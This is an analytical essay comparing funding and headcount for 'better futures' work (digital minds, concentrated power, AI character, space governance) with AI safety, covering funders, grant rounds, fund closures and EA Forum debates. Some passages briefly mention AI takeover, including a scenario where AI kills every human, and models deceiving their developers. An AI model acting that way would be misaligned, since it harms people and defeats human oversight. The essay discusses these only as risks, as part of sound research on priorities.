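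Universities have taken up some of the work that the closed Oxford institutes used to do, but their staff lists overstate how much time goes into it. The University of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative describes a three-year project that began in autumn 2026 with money from Longview. Its core team is four philosophy professors with other research interests, and the project pays for one postdoctoral fellow, so it may add little more than one full-time researcher. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy holds an annual summit.

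Training may have a larger effect. *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship* offered 15 people a funded week in Cambridge in August 2026, each with a mentor. If all 15 went on to work full-time in the field, it would grow from 25 to 60 people by between a quarter and three-fifths. Most probably won't, since the fellowship's organisers warn that career paths are less clear than in AI safety. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported in *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) that research training had expanded significantly by early 2026, so the headcount from May 2025 is probably now too low.

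A few more people work on digital minds at AI companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both hired staff for this in the year before Longview's 2026 call. Anthropic also carries out welfare assessments and has given its models a way to leave some conversations. zdgroff pointed out that 22 of the 123 pages in which Anthropic described its Claude 4 models were about whether the models might matter morally. That is 18% of the document, but surely a far smaller share of what Anthropic spent on the models.

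### Who pays for it

Longview has a private digital minds fund but publishes no total for it. Manifund found that Longview publishes a figure only for its frontier AI fund. The 2026 call offered most projects between $50,000 and $2 million, and researchers between $55,000 and $150,000 a year for one or two years. Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, an undated listing copied from a Longview page that is no longer online, mentions about $2.5 million of unfunded projects that Longview had vetted. So money has been a constraint at times, even if Longview now worries more about a shortage of people.

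Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund also funded Longview's first round in 2025. The Navigation Fund has since transferred its part to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

Coefficient Giving was not among the partners in that round, though its general support for the Global Priorities Institute paid for some of this research indirectly. Its main donor, Good Ventures, did not want to fund Forethought and may not want to fund work on digital minds either. Because the field is so small and Coefficient is the largest AI safety funder, a change in its policy would matter more than any other donor's decision. Spending 2% of its expected 2026 AI safety budget on digital minds would provide $20 million.

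Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, is the easiest funder to overcount. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, and Manifund describes five areas for its grants: AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems, reason and democracy, and animal welfare. An equal split would give AI welfare $20 million, but that is probably too high because AI governance is the only AI programme Macroscopic names on its staff page. Some of its money also goes to work unrelated to digital minds. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

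Rethink Priorities publishes the most detailed accounts, and some of the sums are small. Its Worldview Investigations team expected to spend $825,000 in 2025, which also covered comparisons between charitable causes, research on animal sentience and models of how movements grow (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025). For 2026 the organisation asked for $130,000 to study the policy and social implications of digital consciousness, which would pay for less than half of one post at Forethought. It also asked for $50,000 to $200,000 for surveys on how to understand and talk about digital minds.

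These figures do not add up to a budget for the field, but the headcount allows a rough estimate. I take "a few dozen" to mean 25 to 60 people. A plausible annual cost per person ranges from about $150,000, the top of Longview's range for research fellows, to Forethought's $320,000. Multiplying these gives $4 million to $19 million a year for the whole field. An equal share of Macroscopic's budget would exceed even the top of that range, which is another reason to doubt that AI welfare receives so much.

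*Digital minds governance* (2026) reports interviews with specialists about how society should govern digital minds. Everyone who discussed research funding supported increasing it, but people in a field usually want more money for it, so this is weak evidence that more funding would do much good. The interviewers knew of very few researchers in China working on these questions, although some interviewees thought China might be more open to this work than Western countries.

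### Concentrated power

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration as the world's second most pressing problem. Because the charity gives career advice, a high ranking may draw people into the area and make it less neglected. The ranking reflects how important 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is, but doesn't measure how many people already work on it.

Much of this work is hard to separate from AI safety. Research on AI-enabled coups, as Forethought's own work showed, is mostly better futures work by definition but close to AI safety in practice, so AI safety funders can support it without changing their scope. The Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin has done this through its AI Safety Fund, which launched in September 2026 with a commitment of €50 million over three to seven years and lists power concentration among its six areas. Manifund expects the fund to give roughly $10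 million in 2026. If that were split equally among the six areas, a little under $2 million would go to work on concentrated power, and Manifund already counts all of it as AI safety funding.

Even when a funder is concerned about concentrated power, its grants may not address the problem. In *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, Foresight Institute argues that AI development may place too much computing power, talent and decision-making in a few hands. In response, it offers grants, offices and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and a recipient might use one to speed up ordinary science. That could spread capability more widely, but it is very different from trying to prevent a coup.

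The largest counting problem is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its 2026 round had two special tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with attributed totals of $31.22 million and $8.02 million. According to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Freedom Track was for work on free speech, privacy, private property and the right of territories to govern themselves, and the Fairness Track was for work against monopolies in advanced AI and on giving poorer countries a say in the technology. Much of this would count as better futures work.

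But the two totals don't show that $39 million went to those aims. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), each track has its own panel of evaluators, and all three panels can consider every eligible application. An alignment laboratory that never mentioned freedom could therefore receive money from the Freedom Track. The fund had expected that track to distribute $2–4 million. It eventually distributed nearly eight times the top of that range, so the total is a poor measure of how many good projects on freedom there were.

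The 2025 results give another reason for caution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sorted that year's recommendations by applicants' stated aims, and $15.4 million of the $34.3 million went to applications that targeted fairness, freedom or both. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts about $29 million of the total as going to AI organisations, which leaves about $5 million for everything else. At least $10 million of the Freedom and Fairness money must therefore have gone to AI organisations. Some of them may work on concentrated power, but many are probably ordinary AI safety groups. I leave the Freedom and Fairness money out of the main counts and show separately what difference it would make.

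### AI character

Work on AI character determines what values a model has, how it reasons about ethics, and what it refuses to do. Most of the people who directly influence this work for AI companies. Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and the political philosopher Iason Gabriel works on similar questions at Google DeepMind. *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* (Baird, 2026) traces Gabriel's interest in joining the company to 2017, when a friend told him to apply. So companies began hiring for this well before Forethought existed.

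Outside the companies, some funders treat AI character as part of work on digital minds. Longview Philanthropy wants companies to build models that consider the interests of all sentient beings, and whose own existence is good if they are sentient. It described work on AI character as especially important to this goal.

Work on AI character can serve survival or flourishing, depending on the trait. A model that never deceives its developers makes AI takeover less likely. A model that helps people think through a moral disagreement, without pushing them towards its own view, could improve a future in which takeover was never a danger. A model that refuses to help someone seize power could serve either goal, depending on how bad the regime would be. Developers train all these traits into the same model, often with the same data, and they also want customers to find it pleasant enough to pay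 for, so spending on character can't be divided cleanly among these purposes.

I have no reliable figure for what companies spend on character. Adding a guess would also make the comparison unfair, because the AI safety totals exclude companies' spending on their own safety research. If 50 people worked on character at a cost of $1 million each, including computing power, that $50 million would more than double the widest count below. But the 2025 AI safety headcount includes about 110 company employees, who would add $110 million to the AI safety total at the same cost per person.

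### Reasoning tools and space governance

AI tools for reasoning could help people forecast, check arguments, negotiate or reflect on their values. Better reasoning would help with almost any problem, including alignment, so this work contributes to both survival and better futures. The same software might help a government notice an approaching pandemic, which is survival work, and help citizens decide how to divide resources in space, which is better futures work.

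Philanthropists show some interest in the area. Macroscopic funds "reason and democracy", which would receive $20 million in 2026 if Macroscopic split its budget equally between its five areas. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original funder, includes AI assistance for human intelligence and "positive moralities" among his priorities. Neither description shows how much money goes to reasoning tools. Rethink Priorities' "moral parliament", a related tool but not an AI system, lets a user enter different moral outlooks and compare how they would divide money between projects. Davis and colleagues reported that in 2025 the team adapted it to handle almost any worldview, as part of the same $825,000 budget.

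The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also taken up human enhancement, a topic that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute largely gave up around 2010. In 2026 the fund set aside $2–4 million for technologies that improve people's bodies and minds, and for philosophical research on how to use them. Its main argument is that smarter humans could keep pace with AI and avoid being replaced by it, which makes this closer to survival work than it first appears.

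Space governance has the least identifiable funding. It is one of the five topics Forethought chose for 2026, so an equal share of Forethought's budget would be $0.8 million to $1 million. The Foresight Institute lists space among its focus areas, but that could as easily mean engineering as rules about ownership. The counts below include no money for space governance outside Forethought, so they certainly underestimate its funding.

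### Three ways to count

The narrow count includes only work explicitly aimed at a near-best future. The low estimate is about $1 million, a quarter of Forethought's budget. The high estimate is about $5 million, which covers Forethought's whole budget and leaves some room for people elsewhere, such as Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

The middle count adds digital minds, at $4–19 million, and space governance. The wide count also adds concentrated power, AI character and reasoning tools, for a total of $10–46 million. The low end is the sum of $4 million for the better futures share of Forethought's research, $4 million for digital minds and $2 million from the Berlin fund. The high end uses the higher figures for Forethought and digital minds, keeps the $2 million from Berlin, and adds $20 million for Macroscopic's work on reason and democracy.

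The money ratios use the cautious and full totals for AI safety in 2026, $1.48 billion and $1.85 billion. The staff ratios use 2025 figures because that is the last year with a headcount for both fields. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives those headcounts as 1,100 FTEs in AI safety and eight people at Forethought.

| Count | Money in 2026 | AI safety money is larger by | Staff in 2025 | AI safety staff is larger by | Missing data |
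|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $1–5M | 300 to 1,850 times | 2–8 | 140 to 550 times | Individual academics |
| Middle | $5–24M | 62 to 370 times | 27–68 | 16 to 41 times | Space governance outside Forethought |
| Wide | $10–46M | 32 to 185 times | At least 31 | At most 35 times | Company character teams, most reasoning tools, most work on concentrated power, SFF tracks |

MacAskill and Trammell's estimate that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected best fits the wide count. This count is also the fairest test, because MacAskill includes concentrated power among the most promising ways to improve the future. The estimate fits the middle count only if better futures work receives more than about $15–19 million a year, near the top of the range, and it does not fit the narrow count. Including the missing data would mostly lower the wide ratio. For example, if all the Freedom and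 Fairness money counted, the top of the wide range would rise to $85 million and the lowest ratio would fall from 32 to 17.

Some of the money in the wide count is also in the AI safety total, because Manifund includes Macroscopic and the Berlin fund there. Removing this overlap from the AI safety total would lower the ratios by about 3% at most.

The year matters much more. MacAskill and Trammell published their estimate in August 2025, when AI safety was on course to receive about $566 million. That is 24 to 113 times better futures funding on the middle count, and 12 to 57 times on the wide count. These ratios are approximate, because some of the better futures figures are for 2026, but the estimate looks reasonable for 2025. If AI safety funding has more than tripled since then and better futures funding has grown more slowly, the gap is now wider than the one they had in mind.

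The gap in staff is smaller, at 16 to 41 times on the middle count, which is well within their range. AI safety has more money per person, partly because it pays for computing power and partly because the 2025 headcount probably missed many people. Digital minds research needs less computing power, and some of its researchers are professors whose universities pay most of their salaries. A researcher should therefore expect a smaller advantage than a donor from choosing the more neglected field.

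For a donor, the size of the field they might fund matters more than any of these totals. A $2 million grant, the largest that Longview normally expected to make in its 2026 call, would increase spending on digital minds by 10% to 50% and AI safety funding by about 0.1%. AI safety funders already support research on AI-enabled coups, but the amount spent on it is unknown, so the proportional increase from a $2 million grant is unknown too.

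### Ordinary work on democracy, ethics and human rights

All three counts leave out most of the lawyers, philosophers and campaigners whose ordinary work might also improve the future. These people far outnumber AI safety researchers, so if their work counts, flourishing may not be neglected at all.

Some of this work addresses AI, though the usual reply is that little of it addresses advanced AI. Humanity AI is the coalition behind a $500 million pledge by ten foundations, and its *Open Call for Proposals* offered $10 million for community-led projects in the United States. The coalition wants workers, artists, students and teachers to help decide how companies and governments build and use AI. In October 2026, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, or about $307,000 each. These nonprofits work on local services, the arts and journalism,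 and can use the money to explore how AI might help.

Adding one year of the coalition's pledge ($100 million) and the OpenAI Foundation's $50 million would raise the top of the wide count to $196 million. AI safety would then be only 7.5 to 9.4 times larger, which is below MacAskill and Trammell's range. Counting these two programmes is enough to overturn the estimate, so the reply needs to be more precise than saying that civic groups ignore AI.

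A better version distinguishes current uses of AI from decisions about advanced AI that could last for centuries. A charity that uses a chatbot to help people claim housing benefits may do a lot of good, but it is unlikely to affect who controls superintelligence or whether digital minds have rights. Some of the other work is harder to exclude. A strong local press could help expose an attempt to seize power, and unions that learn to bargain over AI today might later stop a few companies from making every important decision. If a tenth of the $150 million counted for reasons like these, the top of the wide count would be $61 million and the ratio 24 to 30.

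MacAskill and Trammell have to do this discounting through their adjustment for quality, which they don't explain. Counting even a tiny share of a field as large as human rights could greatly increase the total. If a hypothetical field spent $5 billion a year, counting 1% of it would add $50 million, more than the entire wide count. Someone who thinks healthy institutions today are the best preparation for advanced AI could reasonably count more than 1% and conclude that flourishing is barely neglected.

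That person would have to count work on survival in the same way. Diplomats who prevent wars, public health agencies that watch for new diseases and engineers who make software more secure all reduce the risk of catastrophe to some extent, and hardly any of their spending is counted in the AI safety total. Counting ordinary civic work as better futures work without also counting this ordinary safety work would make the gap look smaller than it is.

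## What funders chose in 2026: the Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

In August 2026 EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, closed its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. It replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which opened with about $1 million. The new fund accepts proposals on better futures but expects to spend most of its money on AI safety.

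| Area | Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance | Main focus in practice | Main focus by design |
| Pandemics and nuclear war | Within scope, though biosecurity grants had become rare | Only where they overlap with AI |
| Better futures work | Part of a broad aim of helping future generations flourish | "Flourishing futures" and digital sentience, as a small minority of grants |
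| Other longtermist work | Within scope, with occasional grants for macrostrategy | Only if it concerns advanced AI |

The Long-Term Future Fund's stated scope was wider than its successor's. A donation page for the fund gave its aim as influencing civilisation's long-term trajectory and welcomed proposals with no link to AI. But Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in August 2025 that grants outside AI and biosecurity were rare, in reply to a forum post asking whether it funded anything else. Better futures researchers therefore probably lost little funding, and the new fund explicitly invites them to apply.

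EA Funds has not said how small a "small minority" is. If it means 10%, the first $1 million would provide $100,000, or about one grant. That would still be a generous share for this field. On the middle count of better futures funding ($5–24 million), donors give better futures work between 0.3 and 1.3 cents for every dollar they give AI safety. A fund that split its money 90 to 10 would give it 11 cents. Some better futures work might also fit the main focus, which includes "post-AGI governance", or how to govern the world after AGI arrives.

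Neglect influenced the size of the new fund's grants more than its choice of causes. Most grants will be below $150,000, because large funders rarely handle sums that small, and EA Funds expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. The fund dropped most biosecurity and nuclear work because it saw fewer opportunities there and had little in-house expertise. It attributes its openness to wider causes to recent developments and debates on the EA Forum, but doesn't compare how neglected those causes are.

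Nobody outside the fund can yet check how it applies these priorities. Manifund found no published grants as of November 1, nearly three months after the launch. EA Funds has promised its first quarterly report, with a breakdown by cause, before the end of 2026.

### Why the old fund closed

The LTFF still had money when it closed. According to Manifund, it gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it had about $3.7 million left, enough for three more years at the 2025 pace.

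The fund was short of people who wanted to do the grantmaking. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) explained that the part-time managers had other work they thought more valuable. The fund had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, because he thought they had better judgement than full-time grantmakers. Some of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals and companies, were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he found himself considering only grants the centre could easily handle.

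About three-quarters of the remaining money is going to the kinds of project the old fund usually supported, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round. The rest became the new fund's seed money. Parikh chose a new name because he thought the LTFF's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and the new team had not yet earned that reputation. He is staying on as an adviser.

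### What small donors can still support

Longview Philanthropy closed a public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, at about the same time. The fund had raised money from more than 2,000 donors since August 2022 and granted over $3.5 million. Longview said that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that its own strength is advising major donors.

That fund supported work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, so its closure removed a way to support survival work but not better futures. Longview's digital minds fund remains, but Longview's private funds take only donors who give more than $100,000. Someone with $1,000 for better futures can donate directly to an organisation such as Forethought, or to the Transformative AI Fund, where most of the money will go to other work.

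Small donors have also lost independent advice. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate effectively, had split its own catastrophic risk fund between the two funds that closed since 2023. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it reported that it had approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's nuclear weapons fund. It plans more evaluations in early 2027, including one of the Transformative AI Fund, which for now it lists as an option but does not recommend.

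### The money that may be coming

EA Funds launched the new fund partly because it expects far more money soon. It relies on Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, who estimated how much the wealth from two AI companies could add to giving. Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three sources at May 2026 valuations:

OpenAI Foundation: $850 billion × 26% ≈ $220 billion

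Anthropic's founders: $900 billion × 13% × 80% ≈ $90 billion

Anthropic's staff: about $60 billion

The 13% is a cautious guess at the founders' combined stake, and the 80% is the share they have pledged to give away. The owners of this $370 billion would give $37 billion a year if they spent 10% of it annually. Doubling both valuations and raising the rate to 15% gives $111 billion a year, which Ransohoff rounds down to about $100 billion. Americans now give about $600 billion a year to all causes. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought the estimates were reasonable as orders of magnitude.

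Anthropic has since become worth much more. In November it sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At the closing price of $87.64 on November 23, the company's Public Benefit Fund held about $74 billion in stock. Staff pledges and the company's matching shares came to about $70 billion more, and the founders' pledge would be worth about $118 billion at that price. These total about $262 billion, compared with the $150 billion Ransohoff counted for Anthropic in May. She could not have included the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October.

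Hardly any of this money can reach charities yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. Staff can also put shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The historian Benjamin Soskis says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

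Much of the money may also go to other causes. Anthropic's early commitments include $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for placing fellows at nonprofits and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has separately given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) tried to estimate how much of Ransohoff's total would go to AI safety, allowing for when donors can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose.

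Even 5% of the $37 billion would be $1.85 billion a year, about as much as the whole AI safety field is expected to receive in 2026. If that much went to AI safety and better futures work received none of the new money, AI safety's lead in funding would roughly double.

### When organisations are scarcer than money

EA Funds argues that AI safety does not have enough organisations to use such sums well. Many courses and fellowships train individuals, but there is much less help for people starting an organisation. Good founders are rare, and a person with a safe job may not want to spend months looking for a first grant. Sometimes a pilot project depends on getting $25,000. EA Funds therefore wants to spend early, so that the organisations exist when the larger donors arrive. It cites Coefficient Giving, which in 2026 raised its planned support for the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175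 million to $1 billion for similar reasons.

This matters because the argument from neglect depends on a field being able to turn an extra dollar into extra work. Suppose a field needs one organisation for every $2 million it spends. A field with ten organisations and $20 million can't use another dollar until someone founds an eleventh. A field with 500 organisations and $1 billion is in the same position. The small field is still 50 times more neglected, but only founders, and donors who help them get started, can take advantage of that.

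Real fields are less rigid. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill sketches a standard production formula in which output depends on money (K), labour (L), and the culture and knowledge that determine how well people use both (A):

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

He thinks α is below 0.5 for both survival and better futures work, so labour matters more than money. With α at 0.3, for example, doubling only the money would raise output by 23%, while doubling only the labour would raise it by 62%. He suspects money is an even poorer substitute for people than this formula implies. If so, the staff ratio of 16 to 41 on the middle count is a better guide than the much larger ratio for money.

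The evidence for a shortage of organisations is mixed. Forethought expected in late 2025 to find more good researchers than it could afford. At the smallest scale, a 2026 grant round called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91. It had enough money for 33, though some of the others may have found funding elsewhere. Both cases suggest that money still helps when it goes to the right recipients. The shortage also varies by cause. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and its proposals include developing and distributing new vaccines for diseases of the world's poorest people. Better futures work has no comparable programme ready to expand.

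Research on better futures also gets less help with founding organisations. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million, but it filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. BlueDot Impact's seed grants are for AI safety and biosecurity. Someone starting an organisation to study the legal rights of digital minds would probably not qualify for either, but could apply to the Transformative AI Fund. That option may matter more to such a founder than the fund's tiny budget suggests.

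Parikh doubts that limited time for evaluating grants is the biggest obstacle to spending billions well. He worries more about whether people in AI safety will notice and act on important ideas that others have missed. If he is right, more founders alone would not be enough, because they could all start variations of what already exists.

### Whether to widen the priorities

MacAskill wrote his essay for people who run effective altruist organisations. Some of them thought effective altruism had done its job by helping to start AI safety, while others wanted to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that the movement continue its existing work and also take on the broader task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. This task would include AI character and welfare, protecting democracy, preventing AI-enabled coups and governing space.

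He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising to 30% or more over time. He meant the whole movement, but 15% of an AI safety workforce of about 1,540 would alone be about 231 people. They would be moving into fields that had 27 to 68 people in 2025 by the middle count, so the last person to move would gain much less from switching than the first.

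His argument about neglect covers recruitment as well as current numbers. AI safety has MATS and other fellowships, and a technical researcher can earn about $1 million a year, including shares, when starting at some AI companies. Almost nothing comparable draws people into the other areas. He concluded that a person entering one of them would generally do more good than one more person in technical AI safety or the related parts of governance.

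He said the biggest reason for caution was the lack of organisations, since most people would have to wait for a chance to join one. One reader warned against moving experienced people to the next cause too quickly, because they would lose skills and influence that took years to build. MacAskill replied that some of his proposed areas might disappoint, but he was confident that some would not. He added that choosing the wrong priorities would waste much of the movement's potential.

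MacAskill accepts that the case for keeping most money in AI safety is strongest for donors who think AI takeover is very likely or expect AGI within about three years. A takeover could undo any earlier progress on AI rights or the fair division of space. AI safety also has organisations that can use money now.

Parts of a well-funded field can still be neglected. EA Funds considers small, new AI safety projects neglected, although BlueDot Impact alone had made 1,276 grants by November 2026. A donor can stay in AI safety and still fund neglected work by finding a good project that larger funders have missed.

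Funders could keep most of their money in AI safety and still greatly increase funding for better futures. Moving 1% of the $1.85 billion would provide $18.5 million, which would nearly double better futures funding if current funding is at the top of the middle range and nearly quintuple it if it is at the bottom. It is less clear whether better futures work could use even that much within a year.

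### When to spend, and who should decide

Donors can avoid that limit by waiting. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson discuss the case for saving most philanthropic money until AI can greatly speed up research. By then, investments in AI might have grown 10- to 100-fold. AI workers that can fully replace humans would also end the shortage of staff, and donors could direct them to neglected subjects such as population ethics, which need thought more than equipment.

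MacAskill worries that this argument fails if people have to learn how to give well through slow, real-world experience that AI labour can't speed up. In a draft, he estimated that a large donor might want to give only 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the figure at 30–50%.

Manifund's main objection to waiting is that future donors already own AI shares. A donor who gives $1 billion today might provide half of all the money in a field. If they invest it instead and it grows tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others may be waiting to give will also grow tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of a trillion. This assumes that impact depends on a donor's share of total funding, and that the other donors do give. Manifund adds that organisations need years to find out what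 works and to earn trust, so giving now creates better opportunities later. Manifund stands to gain from this advice, since it suggests itself as a place to send $100 million.

The disagreement is about very large donors, and it is easy to overstate how much it matters for better futures. Someone with a $1 billion budget who followed the 5% advice would still give $50 million by the end of 2029, or about $15 million a year. If they gave it all to better futures work, the field would probably struggle to absorb it.

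Waiting to donate also makes more sense for some causes than for others. A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argued that it suits people who think a civilisation could easily survive and still miss most of what it might achieve. They worry relatively less about extinction, and the best ways to influence the future may become clearer later. Someone who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover cannot wait until the danger has passed. But a better futures donor who saves everything could also miss early decisions, such as which values companies give their models.

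People who wait may also change their minds about what they want to achieve. As one remedy, MacAskill and Davidson discuss giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a written constitution. MacAskill returned to the subject with Mia Taylor in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October podcast about why wealthy donors should consider letting others decide much of their giving. Delegation would help with the shortage of attention that closed the LTFF, since a new billionaire is unlikely to have time to judge hundreds of small proposals. But a donor who gives irrevocably cannot step in if the foundation performs badly, and a constitution written in 2026 may not suit a world that AI has transformed.

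Forethought thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A few thousand dollars will not overwhelm any field, and a small organisation that needs money to run a pilot may not exist by the time larger donors are ready to give.

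## Debates over moving effort from survival to flourishing

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week from 17 to 23 March 2025 on the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...". In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) explained that "on the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two goals. "Our" covered all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI systems. Increasing the value of the future meant doing so by means other than preventing extinction.

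Users voted by placing their picture on a line across the Forum's front page, running from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They could attach a comment and change their vote later. Each comment appeared with a percentage for the strength of the vote, or two percentages if the user had changed it.

The organisers' wrap-up post, *Best of*, shows the final result as a picture of the line, without numbers, but the comments allow a partial count. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), 84 commenters have a percentage beside their names. Nearly two-thirds of them disagreed with the statement, just over a third agreed, and one was exactly neutral. The median commenter disagreed mildly, at between 20% and 25%. Seven disagreed completely, four agreed completely, and 27 were within 30 points of neutral.

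So these commenters leaned mildly towards improving the future. The margin among all commenters was probably narrower, because about 25 other comments give no percentage and more of them favour reducing extinction risk than oppose it. People who voted without commenting may have leaned either way, and there could be many of them, since an earlier debate week on AI welfare drew 558 voters, according to *AI Welfare Debate Week Retrospective*.

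Eleven of the 84 changed their vote, six towards disagreeing and five towards agreeing, and none seems to have crossed the middle. The week's arguments therefore did little to shift the balance among commenters. All the voters chose to take part, and most were presumably effective altruists who read the Forum, so they do not represent funders or researchers.

### What the votes meant

People who voted against the statement were often voting for AI safety. Under MacAskill and Trammell's definitions, preventing an AI takeover is survival work. In the debate, however, an AI that killed every human and then ran its own civilisation would not have caused extinction, because the AI would be intelligent life from Earth. MacAskill pointed this out in a post collected on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page. He said that most AI safety work therefore counted as increasing the value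 of the future, and he expected few people who understood the statement to agree with it.

Cotton-Barratt, for example, voted 86% disagree while saying the risk from AI deserves the most attention. Another user asked whether he had voted at the wrong end of the scale. William Kiely agreed fairly strongly with the statement, but only after deciding to ignore the definition. Before the week began, Ryan Greenblatt wrote under Tremlett's announcement that his answer depended on whether an AI takeover that left some people alive counted as extinction. He guessed only about a third of takeovers would kill nearly everyone.

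People with similar priorities could therefore vote on opposite sides, and the votes against the statement don't show support for moving money out of AI safety. They are better evidence that the commenters thought literal extinction unlikely or did not think survival was enough.

Forum users discussed the subject again in April 2026, this time without a vote. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, linked to MacAskill's series and invited questions for Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of its chapters. One reader, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, expected people to redesign themselves and their descendants so thoroughly that the future would be neither good nor bad on average. Moorhouse replied that the series kept its argument focused by leaving out futures worse than nothing, but that he and MacAskill did not think such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore.

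The exchange showed that the usual calculation, including MacAskill and Trammell's illustrative F of 10%, assumes that the future is good on average. If F were zero, raising S would add nothing to S × F, and only raising F would help. If F were negative, survival would make things worse. Someone who shares the reader's view therefore has a stronger reason to work on better futures than the series gives, but it is a reason to prevent bad outcomes and not necessarily to pursue the best ones.

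### Does anyone know what would work?

David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, accepted that better futures work is the more neglected of the two, at least among effective altruists. But he argued that it is much less tractable, because long-term trajectories are complex, there is little evidence about how to change them, and nobody has identified interventions that reliably help. With extinction, people know roughly where the danger comes from and can work on particular safeguards, such as biosecurity.

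Several voters who agreed with the statement gave tractability as their main reason. One of them, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much harder. Nick Laing asked for an example of work from 20 years ago that aimed at the long-run future and still mattered. He expected most such efforts to lose nearly all their value within a couple of decades.

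The abolition of slavery, votes for women and the ban on poison gas have all lasted much longer than 20 years, which suggests that values and institutions can change durably. But the people behind these changes mostly wanted to help those alive at the time, and they could see whether they were succeeding. These cases therefore support work on present decisions, such as how companies treat AI systems or who can give orders to a military AI, more than they support research on distant galaxies.

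Extinction work has a version of the same problem. The commenter lilly, who voted 79% disagree, argued that a project is worth funding on these grounds only if it reduces the risk over the long term. She said she had seen few that seemed likely to do so. Preventing one pandemic does not help much if another kills everyone a century later. Still, donors can inspect a working vaccine or a secure laboratory in the meantime, and better futures work has few equivalents.

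The fullest case for the other side since then is *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). He works for Forethought, which gives him a stake in the argument, as he discloses in his first sentence. He assumes a 10% risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. He also assumes that any other future in which humanity survives is worth 1% as much as a near-best one.

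Value of surviving: 10% × 1 + 90% × 0.01 = 0.109

Loss from the extinction risk: 10% × 0.109 = 0.0109

Gain from each extra percentage point of near-best futures: 90% × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0089

On these figures, raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points would do as much good as removing all extinction risk. Bentham's Bulldog puts it at 1.9 points, so his own assumptions support his conclusion slightly more strongly than he claims. The result depends heavily on the assumption that ordinary futures are worth only 1% of the best. If they were worth half as much as the best, the required increase would be about 12 points.

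Manheim could accept this arithmetic and still ask how anyone would add even one point. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a concerted research effort might add a few. In support, he cites cases in which a few early thinkers had a large influence, including John Locke on democracy and Bostrom on superintelligence. These cases are all successes, and nobody has counted the early thinkers who were ignored.

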